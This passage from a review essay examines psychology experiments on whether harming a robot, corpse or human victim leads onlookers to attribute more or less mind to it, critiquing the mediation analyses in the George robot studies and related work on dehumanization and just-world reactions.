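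The burn may also have suggested wrongdoing by itself, since a viewer who sees a burned face next to a taser can guess that someone used the taser on it. Viewers have less reason to guess this when the face is next to a flower, and the burn still raised the robot's rating a little in that case. But a burn also makes a robot look as if it has skin, and people may attribute more mind to a robot with skin whether or not it has been harmed. The experiment therefore leaves open the possibility that visible injury can raise perceived mind without any wrongdoing, but it doesn't refute the finding on accidents.

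The prediction about helping has been tested once, with mixed results. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, had 129 people read, in Japanese, about a housework robot that had broken down and was waving its arms meaninglessly. In the story, either "you" or a relative repaired the robot with a screwdriver or just moved it to the next room. Readers who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. This can't be explained by the robot working again, because readers thought it no more capable of pleasure when a relative repaired it than when a relative moved it.

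Ward, Olsen and Wegner's readers were all onlookers, so they should be compared with the readers who imagined a relative, and helping had no effect on those readers. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that bad events make a stronger impression than good ones and lead people to look for an intention behind them, so an onlooker may not see a household repair as a moral act. That is plausible, but each group had only about 32 people, too few to rule out a modest effect on onlookers. For now, the evidence for dyadic completion in onlookers comes almost entirely from studies of harm.

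The result removes one worry about the original experiments, which compared stories of harm with stories of good care. If care also raised mind ratings, this comparison would understate the effect of harm, but it is about right if onlookers hardly respond to care.

### Victims in supposedly harmless wrongs

If people complete the pattern, they should find victims even in wrongs that seem to have none. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt devised an example in which a brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. Many people say this is wrong. When an interviewer points out that the story rules out each harm they suggest, they often stick to their judgment but can't say why. Haidt concluded that the judgment comes from a feeling, such as disgust, and that people look for reasons afterwards. On that view, people mention victims to justify a judgment they have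 already made.

In 2014 Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested whether people see victims automatically or invent them to defend a judgment, by varying how long participants had to answer. Inventing a victim takes time, so if people were doing that, those with more time should have seen more victims. Wieringa and colleagues report that participants instead saw fewer victims in impure but apparently harmless acts when they had time to respond than when they had to hurry. Gray, Schein and Ward concluded that people see a victim automatically and may then reconsider.

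The result is good evidence that victims aren't always afterthoughts, but weaker evidence that hurried people really perceive a victim. People who have only a second or two to say whether a disgusting act has a victim may say yes because the act is bad and "victim" is a negative word. With more time, they would notice that the question was more specific. Gray, Schein and Ward also found signs of the effect without asking about victims. For example, people perceived more suffering after thinking about such wrongs, even though the wrongs had no obvious victim.

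These experiments support the first half of dyadic completion better than the second. A person who thinks that someone must have suffered from the incest can choose the siblings, their parents, their future partners or others who already have minds, so she doesn't have to credit anything new with one. With George she has fewer choices, and the theory needs her to attribute the suffering to a machine. Only experiments with victims like George, Ann and the corpse can show whether people will credit something new with a mind.

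### Other explanations for the rise

Wieringa and colleagues suspected that George's "surprising emotional capabilities" had contributed to the effect. Someone who has just read that a robot shows fear may already half believe that it can suffer, and reading about the stabbing may then strengthen that belief. They therefore had some participants read about a George without emotional abilities. In a pretest with 75 people, the emotional robot scored 3.25 out of 7 for the capacity to feel, and the unemotional one 1.48.

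Stabbing raised the pain rating of the emotional robot by 0.34 points in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second. For the unemotional robot, the rises were 0.25 and 0.23. Neither experiment gave clear evidence that harm affects the two robots differently. The rise for the unemotional robot could be chance in either experiment alone, but with the two combined, a rise that large would occur by chance only about once in 50 times. So harm seems to raise pain ratings even when the robot isn't described as emotional. That description may still make the effect larger, and the experiments were too small to rule that out. Describing George as emotional raised the pain ratings by 0.8 to 1 point, more than twice as much as stabbing it did.

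Another objection is that participants may be sensibly inferring a mind from how someone treats an entity. People don't usually torture things that can't feel, so if a man keeps stabbing a robot, perhaps he knows something about it that participants don't. This inference would explain the rise in perceived mind without a moral pattern, and also why accidents have less effect. Dropping a scalpel by mistake reveals nothing about what the robot can feel.

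The details of the stories count against this objection. The nurse wants money, and starving Ann would get it for her whether or not Ann felt anything. Richardson envies George's creator, and he can spite him by ruining a machine that feels nothing. Neither motive suggests that the culprit believes the victim can suffer, and in Ann's case the reader has even learned that she can't. The objection is stronger against the rewritten story, in which Richardson knows that he is harming the robot, since a reader could take that as a hint that the robot can suffer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add that Richardson is certain that George feels nothing. If the ratings still rose, readers could not be getting their belief from him.

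Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who reads about a stabbing and is then asked whether the victim can feel pain can easily see a connection. But each group in Ann's experiment read only one version of the story, so participants couldn't see that the researchers were comparing harm with care. The meat eaters could see the comparison in their study, because they rated a grazing animal and then one bound for slaughter. People who read about an accident would probably have made the same guess as people who read about a deliberate attack, but their ratings did not change in the same way.

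Participants may also have used the ratings to condemn the culprit, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. A reader who is appalled by the nurse may not want to mark "strongly disagree" when asked whether Ann can feel pain, because that seems to take the nurse's side. She marks a slightly higher number without believing anything new about Ann. Deliberate harm appalls people more than accidents do, so this explanation fits the finding on intention just as well as dyadic completion does. Researchers could test it by letting participants say what they think of the culprit before they rate the victim, so that they don't need to use the ratings to say it.

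Ratings near the bottom of the scale cause another problem, which Küster and Swiderska mention. When most people give a robot or a corpse the lowest possible score, the average can rise but can hardly fall. If a shocking story simply makes some people answer more carelessly, nearly all their careless answers will be higher and raise the average. And if some readers respond to harm by denying the victim a mind, as meat eaters seem to, they can't choose a lower score. The four experiments could therefore detect a rise more easily than a drop, so they don't rule out that some readers denied the victims a mind.

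People may also interpret questions about the dead and the unconscious in unexpected ways. An earlier study seemed to show that people attribute more mind to the dead than to patients in a vegetative state. Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd ran two experiments with clearer questions and found that people did not attribute more to the dead. Differences in interpretation could affect comparisons between a harmed corpse and an unharmed one, even if researchers ask both groups the same questions. A story about a violation may make readers think of the person who died, while a story without one may leave them thinking of a body. The two groups would then be rating different things.

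### Whether every wrong needs a victim

Critics of dyadic morality have mostly disputed its larger claim, that people understand all wrongs as harm. Supporters of its main rival, moral foundations theory, believe that people have several separate moral concerns, including harm, loyalty, authority and purity. On their view, a person can condemn incest as impure without thinking that it hurts anyone. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) agree with Gray that perceiving minds is central to moral judgment, but they think he is almost certainly wrong to tie moral condemnation so closely to harm between people. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, admire the simplicity of dyadic morality but doubt that it can account for several recent findings about moral judgment.

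Gray's side replies that people who seem to be defending purity or tradition often do see harm. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), mentions a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked the researchers for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. How much this example supports Gray depends on the kind of harm the preacher meant. Another SPSP essay accuses Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch" between two versions of their claim. The weak version is easy to defend because it counts damage to groups, institutions and even spiritual things as harm, which covers almost anything people object to. The strong version is that people condemn an act because they perceive a victim with a mind who suffers from it, and evidence for the weak version doesn't support this.

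The George experiments are a useful test of the strong version, although Wieringa and colleagues designed them for another purpose. In both experiments, participants rated stabbing the robot at least two points more wrong than oiling it, a difference of about two standard deviations, but they rated its capacity for pain only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when it was stabbed. Most disagreed that George could feel pain but still thought the stabbing was wrong. If they were judging the act by how much the victim suffered, they should also have thought it worse to stab the emotional robot than the unemotional one, but they did not clearly do so.

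A defender of the theory could say that participants had some other victim in mind. In the first experiment the victim might be George's creator, but in the second Richardson was himself the creator, and participants still condemned him. Perhaps they thought that a man who stabs robots would be dangerous to people. They did judge him to be much less kind and helpful in general than the man who maintained the robot. But such a danger is harm only in the weak sense, and it gives no reason to think that George can feel the scalpel.

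So people can evidently condemn an attack on a robot without seeing much of a mind in it. This counts against the strong version of the theory, but the harm-made mind requires only that a wrong makes some people more inclined to see a victim who can suffer. People could condemn the violation of a dead body as impure without seeing any victim, yet participants who read about the mortician attributed more mind to the corpse.

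## The case that both effects occur at once

In the experiments with George, people who read about the stabbing rated the robot's capacity for pain higher than people who read about the oiling. Wieringa and colleagues also asked about 18 other capacities, such as fear and planning, and the average of those ratings hardly differed between the two stories. They concluded that harm made readers see more mind in George because they thought it could feel pain, but also made them see less mind in it for some other reason, and that the two effects cancelled out.

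If this is right, the two lines of research may not conflict. Each would have found one of two opposing effects, and which effect is larger would depend on the circumstances. But the conclusion comes from a statistical method that divides an effect into parts, and that method relies on an assumption about how the pain rating is related to the other ratings.

### What changed and what did not

Wieringa and colleagues preregistered both experiments in 2020, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on public record beforehand. They recruited participants online and dropped 23 from each experiment, nearly all for answering suspiciously fast. They expected the stabbing to raise the pain rating, especially for the emotional version of George, and thereby lead people to attribute more mind to the robot in general.

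Pain ratings were only slightly higher when Richardson stabbed the robot than when he oiled it. This difference in treatment accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second. Whether the story described the robot as emotional accounted for about 8% and 14%. The highest average for any group was 2.95, for the emotional robot after a stabbing, which is below the scale's midpoint of 4.

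The evidence for the rise is also much stronger in the second experiment than in the first. Wieringa and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different models predict the data. In both experiments, a model that included harm and emotional ability predicted the data far better than a model with neither, but mostly because of emotional ability. Adding harm to a model that already included emotional ability made the data about twice as probable in the first experiment, which is weak evidence, and about 85 times as probable in the second, which is strong evidence.

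The average of the other 18 ratings was 0.05 points lower after a stabbing in the first experiment and 0.01 lower in the second. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Together, the two experiments are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.15 points to a rise of about 0.10 on the 7-point scale. By contrast, Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported in *The Harm-Made Mind* that harm raised perceived mind overall.

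### Dividing the effect of harm

The total effect of harm on perceived mind is the difference between the two groups' average mind ratings. Wieringa and colleagues split it into an indirect effect through the pain rating and a direct effect, which is the remainder.

The indirect effect is estimated by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much the stabbing raised the pain rating, which was about 0.30 points in the first experiment when averaged over the emotional and unemotional robots. The second is how much the mind rating rises with the pain rating. Among people who had read the same story, those who rated George's capacity for pain one point higher rated the rest of its mind about 0.44 points higher. If each point of pain brings 0.44 points of mind, the stabbing should add 0.30 × 0.44, or about 0.13 points of mind. In the second experiment the numbers were about 0.41 and 0.49, which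 gives 0.20.

The direct effect comes from the same calculation as the 0.44. Wieringa and colleagues used regression to predict each person's mind rating from both the story they read and the pain rating they gave. The direct effect is the predicted difference in mind ratings between two people who gave the same pain rating but read different stories, one about the stabbing and one about the oiling. In the first experiment, the person who read about the stabbing would rate the robot's mind 0.18 points lower.

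| Effect of the stabbing on perceived mind | Experiment 1 (429 people) | Experiment 2 (677 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through pain | +0.13 (0.01 to 0.25) | +0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) |
| Direct | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.02) | −0.21 (−0.33 to −0.09) |
| Total | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.15) | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.15) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the values consistent with the data. Both indirect effects are clearly positive and both direct effects clearly negative, while the total effects could be positive or negative. Statisticians call this a suppression effect, because the opposing effects mask each other in the total. Wieringa and colleagues had planned the analysis but did not expect the negative direct effect. They interpreted it as a sign of dehumanization, and the positive indirect effect as a sign of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to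 something that isn't human.

### How a negative direct effect can arise without dehumanization

The method estimates the "direct effect" by comparing people who gave the same pain rating after reading different stories. Those people may differ in other ways, so the estimate may not show what the stabbing itself did to readers.

Suppose three kinds of people read about George: skeptics, who see very little mind in robots; believers, who see more; and undecided people, who are in between. Suppose also that a stabbing adds one point to everyone's pain rating and changes nothing else. The numbers below are invented.

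| Reader | Pain rating if George is oiled | Pain rating if George is stabbed | Rest of mind, in either story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Undecided | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Believer | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |

Nobody in this example dehumanizes the robot, since each person rates the rest of its mind the same whatever happens to it. Holding pain constant means comparing people who gave the same pain rating. At a pain rating of 2, undecided people who read the oiling story (2.5 for the rest of the robot's mind) are compared with skeptics who read the stabbing story (2.0). At a pain rating of 3, believers who read the oiling story (3.0) are compared with undecided people who read the stabbing story (2.5). Both times, the rating after the stabbing is half a point lower, so the direct effect is −0.5.

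The indirect effect is +0.5, because the stabbing adds one point of pain and each point of pain goes with half a point of mind. The total effect is zero, so the direct effect is -0.5. The stabbing raised only the pain rating, but a researcher who had only the ratings would see what looked like two opposing effects cancelling out. The direct effect is negative because people need less belief in robot minds to give the same pain rating after a stabbing than after an oiling.

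The results for George look very much like this. The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total, so when the total is close to zero and the indirect effect is positive, the direct effect must be negative and about the same size. In the first experiment, 0.13 of the 0.18-point direct effect offsets the indirect effect. In the second, 0.20 of the 0.21 points does. The remainder in each experiment is the total effect, which could easily be due to chance.

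The example shows that the ratings would look the same whether or not readers of the George stories dehumanized the robot. Which reading is right depends on why people who give high pain ratings also give high ratings for the rest of the mind. If believing that George can feel pain leads people to credit it with fear and plans, then the stabbing should have raised the overall rating a little, and something must have cancelled the rise. But if the ratings go together mainly because some people see more mind in machines than others do, or are more willing to choose high numbers, there was no rise to cancel. Wieringa and colleagues randomly assigned the stories but could not randomly assign the pain ratings, so their results can't show which explanation is right. The claim that mind denial relieves meat eaters' discomfort has the same weakness.

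The doubt applies to the positive half of the finding too. If the link between the pain rating and the others isn't causal, the stabbing neither made people see more of a mind in George by way of pain nor made them dehumanize it. Someone who rejects the evidence for dehumanization on these grounds also has to reject the indirect effect as evidence for the harm-made mind, which would leave only the rise in the pain rating itself.

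Researchers could test this directly by changing people's beliefs about pain without involving any harm. They could tell half the participants that George's designers had given it a working sense of pain, then check whether that half also rated its capacity for fear or pleasure higher. If those ratings rose by about half a point for each point added to its rated capacity for pain, the lack of such a rise after a stabbing would need an explanation.

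It would also help to look at each capacity separately. A person who really pictured George as a suffering victim would probably credit it with more fear as well as more pain. If the scalpel in George's "sensors" had only made her think of a machine that detects damage, she might credit it with more pain but no more fear. Wieringa and colleagues have put their data online, so others can check whether fear rose along with pain.

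Küster and Swiderska's results for burned faces may show a similar shortfall. They estimate that a burn raised mind ratings by 0.54 points through pain and empathy, yet the robotic face's average rating rose by only 0.16 to 0.28 points. The comparison is rough because the 0.54 estimate also covers human faces. One would expect such a shortfall if the link between pain, empathy and perceived mind were only partly causal, or if people were dehumanizing the robot.

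### Feeling, planning and a broken robot

Wieringa and colleagues also split the effect separately for experience and agency, and concluded that harm mainly lowered perceived experience. That would fit the dehumanization account, because an entity's capacity to feel gives people a reason not to harm it. The direct effects on experience (−0.19 and −0.22) were both clearly below zero, but neither of the direct effects on agency (−0.15 and −0.19) was clearly below zero.

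These numbers are too close together to support the conclusion. The estimates for agency are nearly as large as those for experience but less precise, so the true effects could be the same size. The arithmetic also explains the effects on experience best. Ratings of feeling closely follow the pain rating, which makes the indirect effects on experience large (+0.15 and +0.25), and the direct effects are almost equal to them in size but opposite in sign.

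The arithmetic explanation fits agency less well. Ratings of planning and memory have much less to do with pain, and the indirect effect on agency in the first experiment was only +0.05. The direct effect was about −0.15, which leaves a net drop of about 0.10 points. This drop could be real, or it could be chance, since the direct effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.39 and +0.10.

If the drop in agency ratings is real, it may have nothing to do with dehumanization. Agency includes memory, communication and recognizing emotions, and a robot whose sensors someone keeps stabbing may lose some of these abilities. The comparison robot is oiled regularly, which should keep it working. A reader could sensibly give the stabbed robot lower ratings because she thinks Richardson has broken it, just as she might expect a person with a head injury to have trouble remembering things. Researchers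 could check this by adding to the story that George still works perfectly after each stabbing.

### Whether different people respond in opposite ways

The claim that harm both raises and lowers perceived mind could mean that both effects occur in the same person, or that some people see more mind in a harmed robot while others see less. Averages can't show which is happening, and Wieringa and colleagues warn that findings about groups may not hold for the individuals in them.

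If the stabbing raised some people's ratings of George's mind and lowered others', the ratings should be more spread out than those of people who read about the oiling. The standard deviation was slightly higher after the stabbing for both versions of George in both experiments, but the difference was clear only for the unemotional robot in the second experiment (0.92 after the stabbing and 0.73 after the oiling). That robot's ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, where many people give the same very low answers, so a rise among only some of them would widen the spread even if nobody's rating fell.

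In the second experiment, the average mind rating stayed flat, but the ratings for the two versions of the robot moved in opposite directions. The emotional George's rating was lower after the stabbing (3.39 against 3.58), and the unemotional George's was higher (2.17 against 2.00). If harm affected both versions equally, a gap this large between the two changes would occur by chance in about three experiments in a hundred. The gap is suggestive because the emotional robot seemed to have more of a mind to lose. But the first experiment showed almost no such gap, with changes of −0.06 and 0.00, and Wieringa and colleagues had predicted a different result, a larger rise in the pain rating for the emotional robot. The pattern therefore needs to be tested in a new experiment.

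Researchers could find out how individuals respond by asking the same people before and after the harm, as Wieringa and colleagues recommend. But participants could then guess what the researchers were comparing, as they could in the slaughter experiments. A person who had already rated George might also repeat her earlier answers to be consistent, which would hide a change in either direction.

### Why people might deny a harmed robot a mind

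If the drop is real, Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may dehumanize the robot to justify harming it, much as meat eaters seem to do with cows. They cite research in which people's willingness to violate moral principles with robots stemmed from a belief that robots can't suffer. But that research concerns whether denying robots a mind makes it easier to harm them, while this explanation of the George experiments requires the harm to cause the denial.

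The readers also seem to have had nothing to justify. They had no part in the stabbing, and they condemned it, whereas people who make excuses for an act normally come to see it as less bad. Discomfort at the thought of suffering doesn't seem to explain the ratings either. A reader who doubted George's mind to avoid that discomfort would have most reason to doubt its capacity for pain, but that was the only rating that went up.

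Another explanation is unease about machines that seem to have minds. In 1970, Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots better the more human they look, until the robots look almost human and become eerie. He called this the uncanny valley. Later researchers extended the idea from looks to mental abilities and called it the uncanny valley of mind. Wieringa and colleagues cite evidence that people can reduce the eerie feeling by denying that a robot has a mind. For this to explain a drop in attributed mind after harm, the stabbing would have to make George more unsettling. Perhaps people who start to wonder whether a robot is in pain find the thought disturbing and tell themselves that it is only a machine.

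If this explanation is right, harm should lower the emotional robot's ratings more than the unemotional one's. The averages in the second experiment fit that prediction, but those in the first hardly do.

Wieringa and colleagues also point out that other researchers found a similar split in how much people like a mistreated robot. In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) asked whether empathy could make people more comfortable with robots that have minds. They described a robot to participants either as a simple tool or as a machine that could think and feel, then showed them a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the harmful version, a man with a hockey stick repeatedly pushed a box out of the robot's reach and then knocked the robot down. In the neutral version, the robot put boxes on a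 shelf and walked around.

A second experiment used longer videos with a wider range of scenes, and a narrator described the robot's abilities. In both experiments, participants rated how likeable the robot was and how compassionate they felt, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Experiment 1 (559 people) | Experiment 2 (396 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, neutral video | 2.35 | 2.23 |
| Empathy, harmful video | 3.45 | 2.55 |
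| Liking, neutral video | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| Liking, harmful video | 3.84 | 3.42 |
| Indirect effect of harm on liking, through empathy | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Remainder (total minus indirect) | −0.26 | −0.26 |

In both experiments, watching the robot being mistreated increased people's empathy for it, and people who felt more empathy liked it better. But once Grundke and colleagues accounted for empathy, people liked the mistreated robot less than the robot in the neutral video. In the first experiment, the positive effect through empathy was larger than this negative effect, and liking rose overall. In the second, empathy rose much less, and liking fell slightly.

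Some of this remainder may again be an artifact of the calculation. In the first experiment, each extra point of empathy went with about 0.36 points of liking. People who are fond of robots probably both like Atlas more and feel sorrier for it, so the true effect of empathy is likely smaller. If a point of empathy added only 0.13 points of liking, empathy would account for the whole rise in liking, leaving no remainder.

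The same answer doesn't work for the second experiment, because liking was 0.14 points lower after the harmful video even without adjusting for empathy. If empathy raised liking at all, something else must have lowered it by more than 0.14 points. But even if the video had no effect on liking, a drop as large as 0.14 points would occur by chance in about nine experiments in a hundred.

Even a real drop in liking would be poor evidence of dehumanization, since people can dislike something without doubting that it has a mind. Grundke and colleagues offer several ordinary reasons for the rest of the drop. A robot that falls over after one push looks bad at its job, Atlas weighs 89 kilograms and could hurt someone when it falls, and somebody has to pick it up and get it working again. They also suggest that failing made the robot seem more human and therefore eerier. If so, people would have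 liked the robot less because they saw more of a mind in it, which is the opposite of dehumanization.

Grundke and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that a robot with a mind makes people uneasy, though. Participants liked the thinking and feeling robot about as much as the simple tool in the first experiment, and more in the second (3.61 against 3.38). The researchers note that Atlas has no face and looks very mechanical, so people may not have found its supposed mind convincing enough to be eerie. People who only read about a robot might also find its mind unconvincing, or they might imagine something much more unsettling than Atlas.

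### Quick and considered responses

Wieringa and colleagues also suggest that the two effects come at different moments. A person who reads about the stabbing would immediately see a victim, as dyadic completion predicts. Then she would think about it, remember that George is a machine, and reject her first impression. Participants in the George experiments could take their time, so their ratings might mix the two responses. This is plausible because Gray, Schein and Ward found that people see fewer victims in harmless wrongs when they have longer to answer.

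Researchers can test this account by varying how much people can think. If it is right, people in a hurry should attribute more mind to a harmed robot than to an unharmed one, because they have no time to reconsider. If reflection produces denial, people with plenty of time should attribute less mind to the harmed robot.

Wieringa and colleagues recommend experiments that suppress or encourage reflection. Researchers could give the George stories to some people who must answer at once, perhaps while keeping a long number in mind, and to others who must wait before they answer.

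The results might support only half of the account. Suppose that people in a hurry saw more mind in the stabbed robot than in the oiled one, while people who had waited rated the two alike. Reflection would then have removed the effect of harm without reversing it. People who reconsider their first impression may return to the view of the robot they would have had if nobody had harmed it. They would be correcting a mistake, which doesn't require a motive to justify the harm.

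Such an experiment would need many participants. Wieringa and colleagues calculated that their second experiment needed at least 555 people to have a good chance of detecting the effects of harm, and comparing such small effects under different conditions takes even more people. The experiment would also need questions specifically about mental capacities, because someone could come to see a robot as colder or less human without thinking it less able to feel.

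If reflection cancels the effect of harm, it should have done so in the George experiments, where readers could take as long as they liked. The ratings of the other 18 capacities fit this prediction, but the pain rating was still higher after the stabbing. Perhaps pain is harder to reconsider because the story is most obviously about pain, or perhaps many participants answered quickly although they didn't have to. If they answered quickly, making readers wait should also remove the rise in the pain rating.

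## Whether it matters who does the harm and who gains

Meat eaters benefit from the slaughter of cows, but readers of the George stories gained nothing from the stabbing. This difference could reconcile the two findings. People may attribute more mind to a victim when they witness someone else's wrong, and less when they did the harm themselves or benefit from it.

The proposal combines two explanations that make different predictions on their own. If mind denial comes from dissonance, a bystander shouldn't change her view of the victim, because she has nothing to justify. Dyadic completion predicts that anyone who sees an act as wrong will look for a victim who can suffer. That should include the culprit, if she admits to herself that she did wrong.

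| Who is judging the victim | Dissonance alone | Dyadic completion alone | The proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who did the harm | Less mind | More mind, if she thinks it was wrong | Less mind |
| Someone who gains from it | Less mind | More mind, if she thinks it was wrong | Less mind |
| A bystander | No change | More mind | More mind |

Comparing the slaughter experiments with the robot experiments can't test the proposal, because they differ in the victim as well as the participant's role. A better test would change only the role. The roast meat experiment comes close. Only the people about to eat meat lowered their ratings, which supports the prediction about people who gain. The proposal also predicts that people without a stake will attribute more mind to the victim, but neither the students waiting for apples nor the vegetarians who read about slaughter did.

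### When people's own group did the killing

Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006), in *Not quite human*, tested the effect of responsibility in three experiments. Participants judged the victims of a mass killing, and some participants learned that their own group was responsible. The killers and victims were humans and fictional aliens in one experiment, British people and Aboriginal Australians in another, and white Americans and Native Americans in the third. Participants saw the victims as less human when their own group was responsible. Knowing only that many victims had died did not have this effect.

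The aliens are useful because participants had no old prejudices against them and gained nothing from the killing. If participants' view of the aliens changed, belonging to the species that killed them must have been enough to change it.

The researchers measured infrahumanization, which means crediting another group with fewer of the emotions that people think only humans have. Most people believe that animals feel fear and joy but not shame or nostalgia, so someone who said the aliens felt a lot of fear but little shame would be infrahumanizing them. Participants rated how much the aliens felt each of 59 emotions on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with earlier data on how uniquely human people consider each emotion.

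This differs somewhat from mind denial, because a person can doubt that aliens feel shame and still believe they feel pain. Even a solid result of this kind would not show whether responsibility makes people think a victim suffers less.

Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people infrahumanize victims to recover their peace of mind after learning something that threatens their view of themselves. Vaes and colleagues (2012), in *We are human, they are not*, interpret the result as moral disengagement. On either account, denying the victims human emotions should make people feel better, but the experiments provide no direct evidence that it does. Participants whose group was responsible also felt more collective guilt, and their guilt was unrelated to how much they infrahumanized the victims. Infrahumanizing could still relieve guilt, because the guiltiest people have the most reason to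 do it, and the two effects could cancel out.

There are also reasons to doubt the main finding. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, point out that the alien experiment did not clearly show that responsibility affected the attribution of uniquely human emotions more than that of other emotions, as infrahumanization requires. The first two of the three experiments also used fairly small samples of psychology students. A later article by Čehajić and colleagues reported the same effect among Serbs judging Bosnian Muslims and among Chileans of European descent judging indigenous Chileans, but it had similar weaknesses.

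Brennan and colleagues therefore ran three preregistered experiments, each with 252 people living in the UK. Two concerned residents of Lagos, Nigeria, who suffer from climate change, and one concerned textile workers who make cheap clothes in bad conditions. One group read that UK residents shared responsibility for the harm. A second group read that oil companies or fashion executives were responsible for the same harm. A third group read about the same people with no mention of harm. In the first two experiments, participants then rated how much these people typically felt each of 16 emotions.

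| Average rating (0 to 100) | UK residents responsible | Companies responsible | No harm mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos, uniquely human, positive | 53.9 | 50.7 | 64.8 |
| Lagos, uniquely human, negative | 43.6 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
| Lagos, shared with animals, positive | 52.4 | 48.9 | 64.3 |
| Lagos, shared with animals, negative | 67.7 | 67.7 | 43.1 |
| Workers, uniquely human, positive | 32.6 | 28.9 | 42.3 |
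| Workers, uniquely human, negative | 50.2 | 49.4 | 43.2 |
| Workers, shared with animals, positive | 22.9 | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| Workers, shared with animals, negative | 73.2 | 74.5 | 57.4 |

Ratings for uniquely human emotions were about the same whether UK residents or companies were responsible. If responsibility led to infrahumanization, the ratings should have been lower when UK residents were responsible. The third experiment returned to Lagos with 64 emotions and a method closer to that of the alien experiment, and responsibility again made no clear difference.

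These experiments also have limits. Buying a cheap shirt is very different from taking part in a massacre. Participants who read that companies were responsible still rated UK residents' responsibility at 44 to 56 out of 100, only 11 to 19 points lower than the group that read about their own country's part. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a drop as small as the one in the newer slaughter experiments.

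The textile workers are still an important case, because people who buy cheap clothes gain from bad working conditions much as meat eaters gain from slaughter. Reminding participants of their part in those conditions did not make them deny the workers human emotions. However, the participants who read about greedy executives presumably buy the same clothes, so the experiment tests the effect of a reminder. People who already gained from the conditions may have adjusted their views of the workers long before the experiment.

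Harm did change the ratings in another way. Participants thought the victims felt more of the negative emotions and less of the positive ones, whoever was responsible. Participants seem to have rated what the victims' lives are like rather than what the victims are able to feel.

Something similar may explain why the average of George's other ratings stayed flat after the stabbing. If some readers rated what the robot was probably feeling, higher ratings for unpleasant states such as fear could have offset lower ratings for pleasant ones, even if nobody dehumanized the robot. This explanation is less likely because the statements about George concerned what it could feel, but the published data could settle the question.

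### Bystanders who turn against a victim

The proposal also does not easily explain how bystanders react. Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, had 72 female students watch another young woman do a learning task in which she seemed to receive painful electric shocks for her mistakes. The students had not caused her pain and gained nothing from it. Yet they described her less favorably when they believed they would keep seeing her suffer and could do nothing about it.

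Melvin Lerner's explanation, which became known as just-world theory, was that people want to believe everyone gets what they deserve, since it is hard to plan a life in a world where disaster strikes at random. Seeing an innocent woman in pain threatens that belief, but an observer who can't rescue her can protect it by deciding that she isn't a very nice person.

The students rated how attractive the woman was as a person, not whether she had a mind, and under the theory they had little reason to doubt that she had one. To deserve her suffering, she would have to be a bad person, and being bad requires intentions. Deciding that she couldn't feel the shocks would also remove the injustice, but that is hard to believe of a woman who is crying out, though it would be much easier to believe of a robot.

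Researchers consistently replicated the finding in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020). In one of these studies, observers thought less of the woman when they believed the shocks were real than when they believed she was acting or would be compensated. Results since 1980 have been mixed, and a few experiments have found that people think better of a victim.

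In a meta-analysis of 55 results, Dawtry and colleagues found that people disparaged victims more in studies where the suffering was vivid and seemed real. The older studies were also the more vivid ones, so changing social attitudes could have explained the pattern equally well. To separate the two explanations, they ran new experiments that varied how participants learned about a victim. For example, some watched a video of a robbery while others read a description. The more emotionally powerful presentation led people to judge the victim more harshly.

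Most experiments on harm to robots use short written stories, which are among the least vivid methods available. The sympathetic response to George may therefore be partly due to the format, and people who had to watch a robot suffer with no way to stop it might respond less kindly. They would then like the robot less, but would not necessarily attribute less mind to it.

Two experiments from 2009 by Delgado and colleagues, described by Vaes and colleagues, bear more closely on mind attribution. Participants dehumanized an outside group after seeing pictures of people being violent, but not after seeing pictures of animal violence or of human suffering without violence. Neither the outside group nor the participants' own group had any part in the violence, so participants had nothing to justify. The experiments show that merely seeing violence can make people harsher toward others, but they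 don't test whether people deny a mind to the victim, because the outside group wasn't the victim.

The most direct counterexample is in *The Harm-Made Mind*, where readers attributed less mind to a fully conscious woman after she was harmed, although they had no part in the harm. Being a bystander is evidently not enough to make people attribute more mind to a victim.

### Harm for gain and harm meant to hurt

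Perpetrators also differ in whether they have a reason to deny their victims a mind. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river to save money has one, because he has no wish for the people downstream to suffer and it would suit him if they felt nothing. A man who beats up his sister's rapist has no such reason, because he would be disappointed to learn that the rapist felt nothing.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, build a theory on this difference. People commit instrumental violence when they knowingly harm someone to get something else, and moral violence when they harm someone because they think the victim deserves it. The theory draws on philosophers who doubt that dehumanization can explain the worst cruelty. Torturers humiliate their victims, make them watch each other suffer and put them through show trials,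 all of which would be pointless with beings that understood nothing.

A punisher needs a victim who meant to do wrong, can feel the punishment and can understand what it is for, so the victim must have both agency and experience. Someone who torments others for fun only needs a victim who can suffer and show it. Rai and colleagues studied punishment, so the claim about cruelty for its own sake is supported only by argument.

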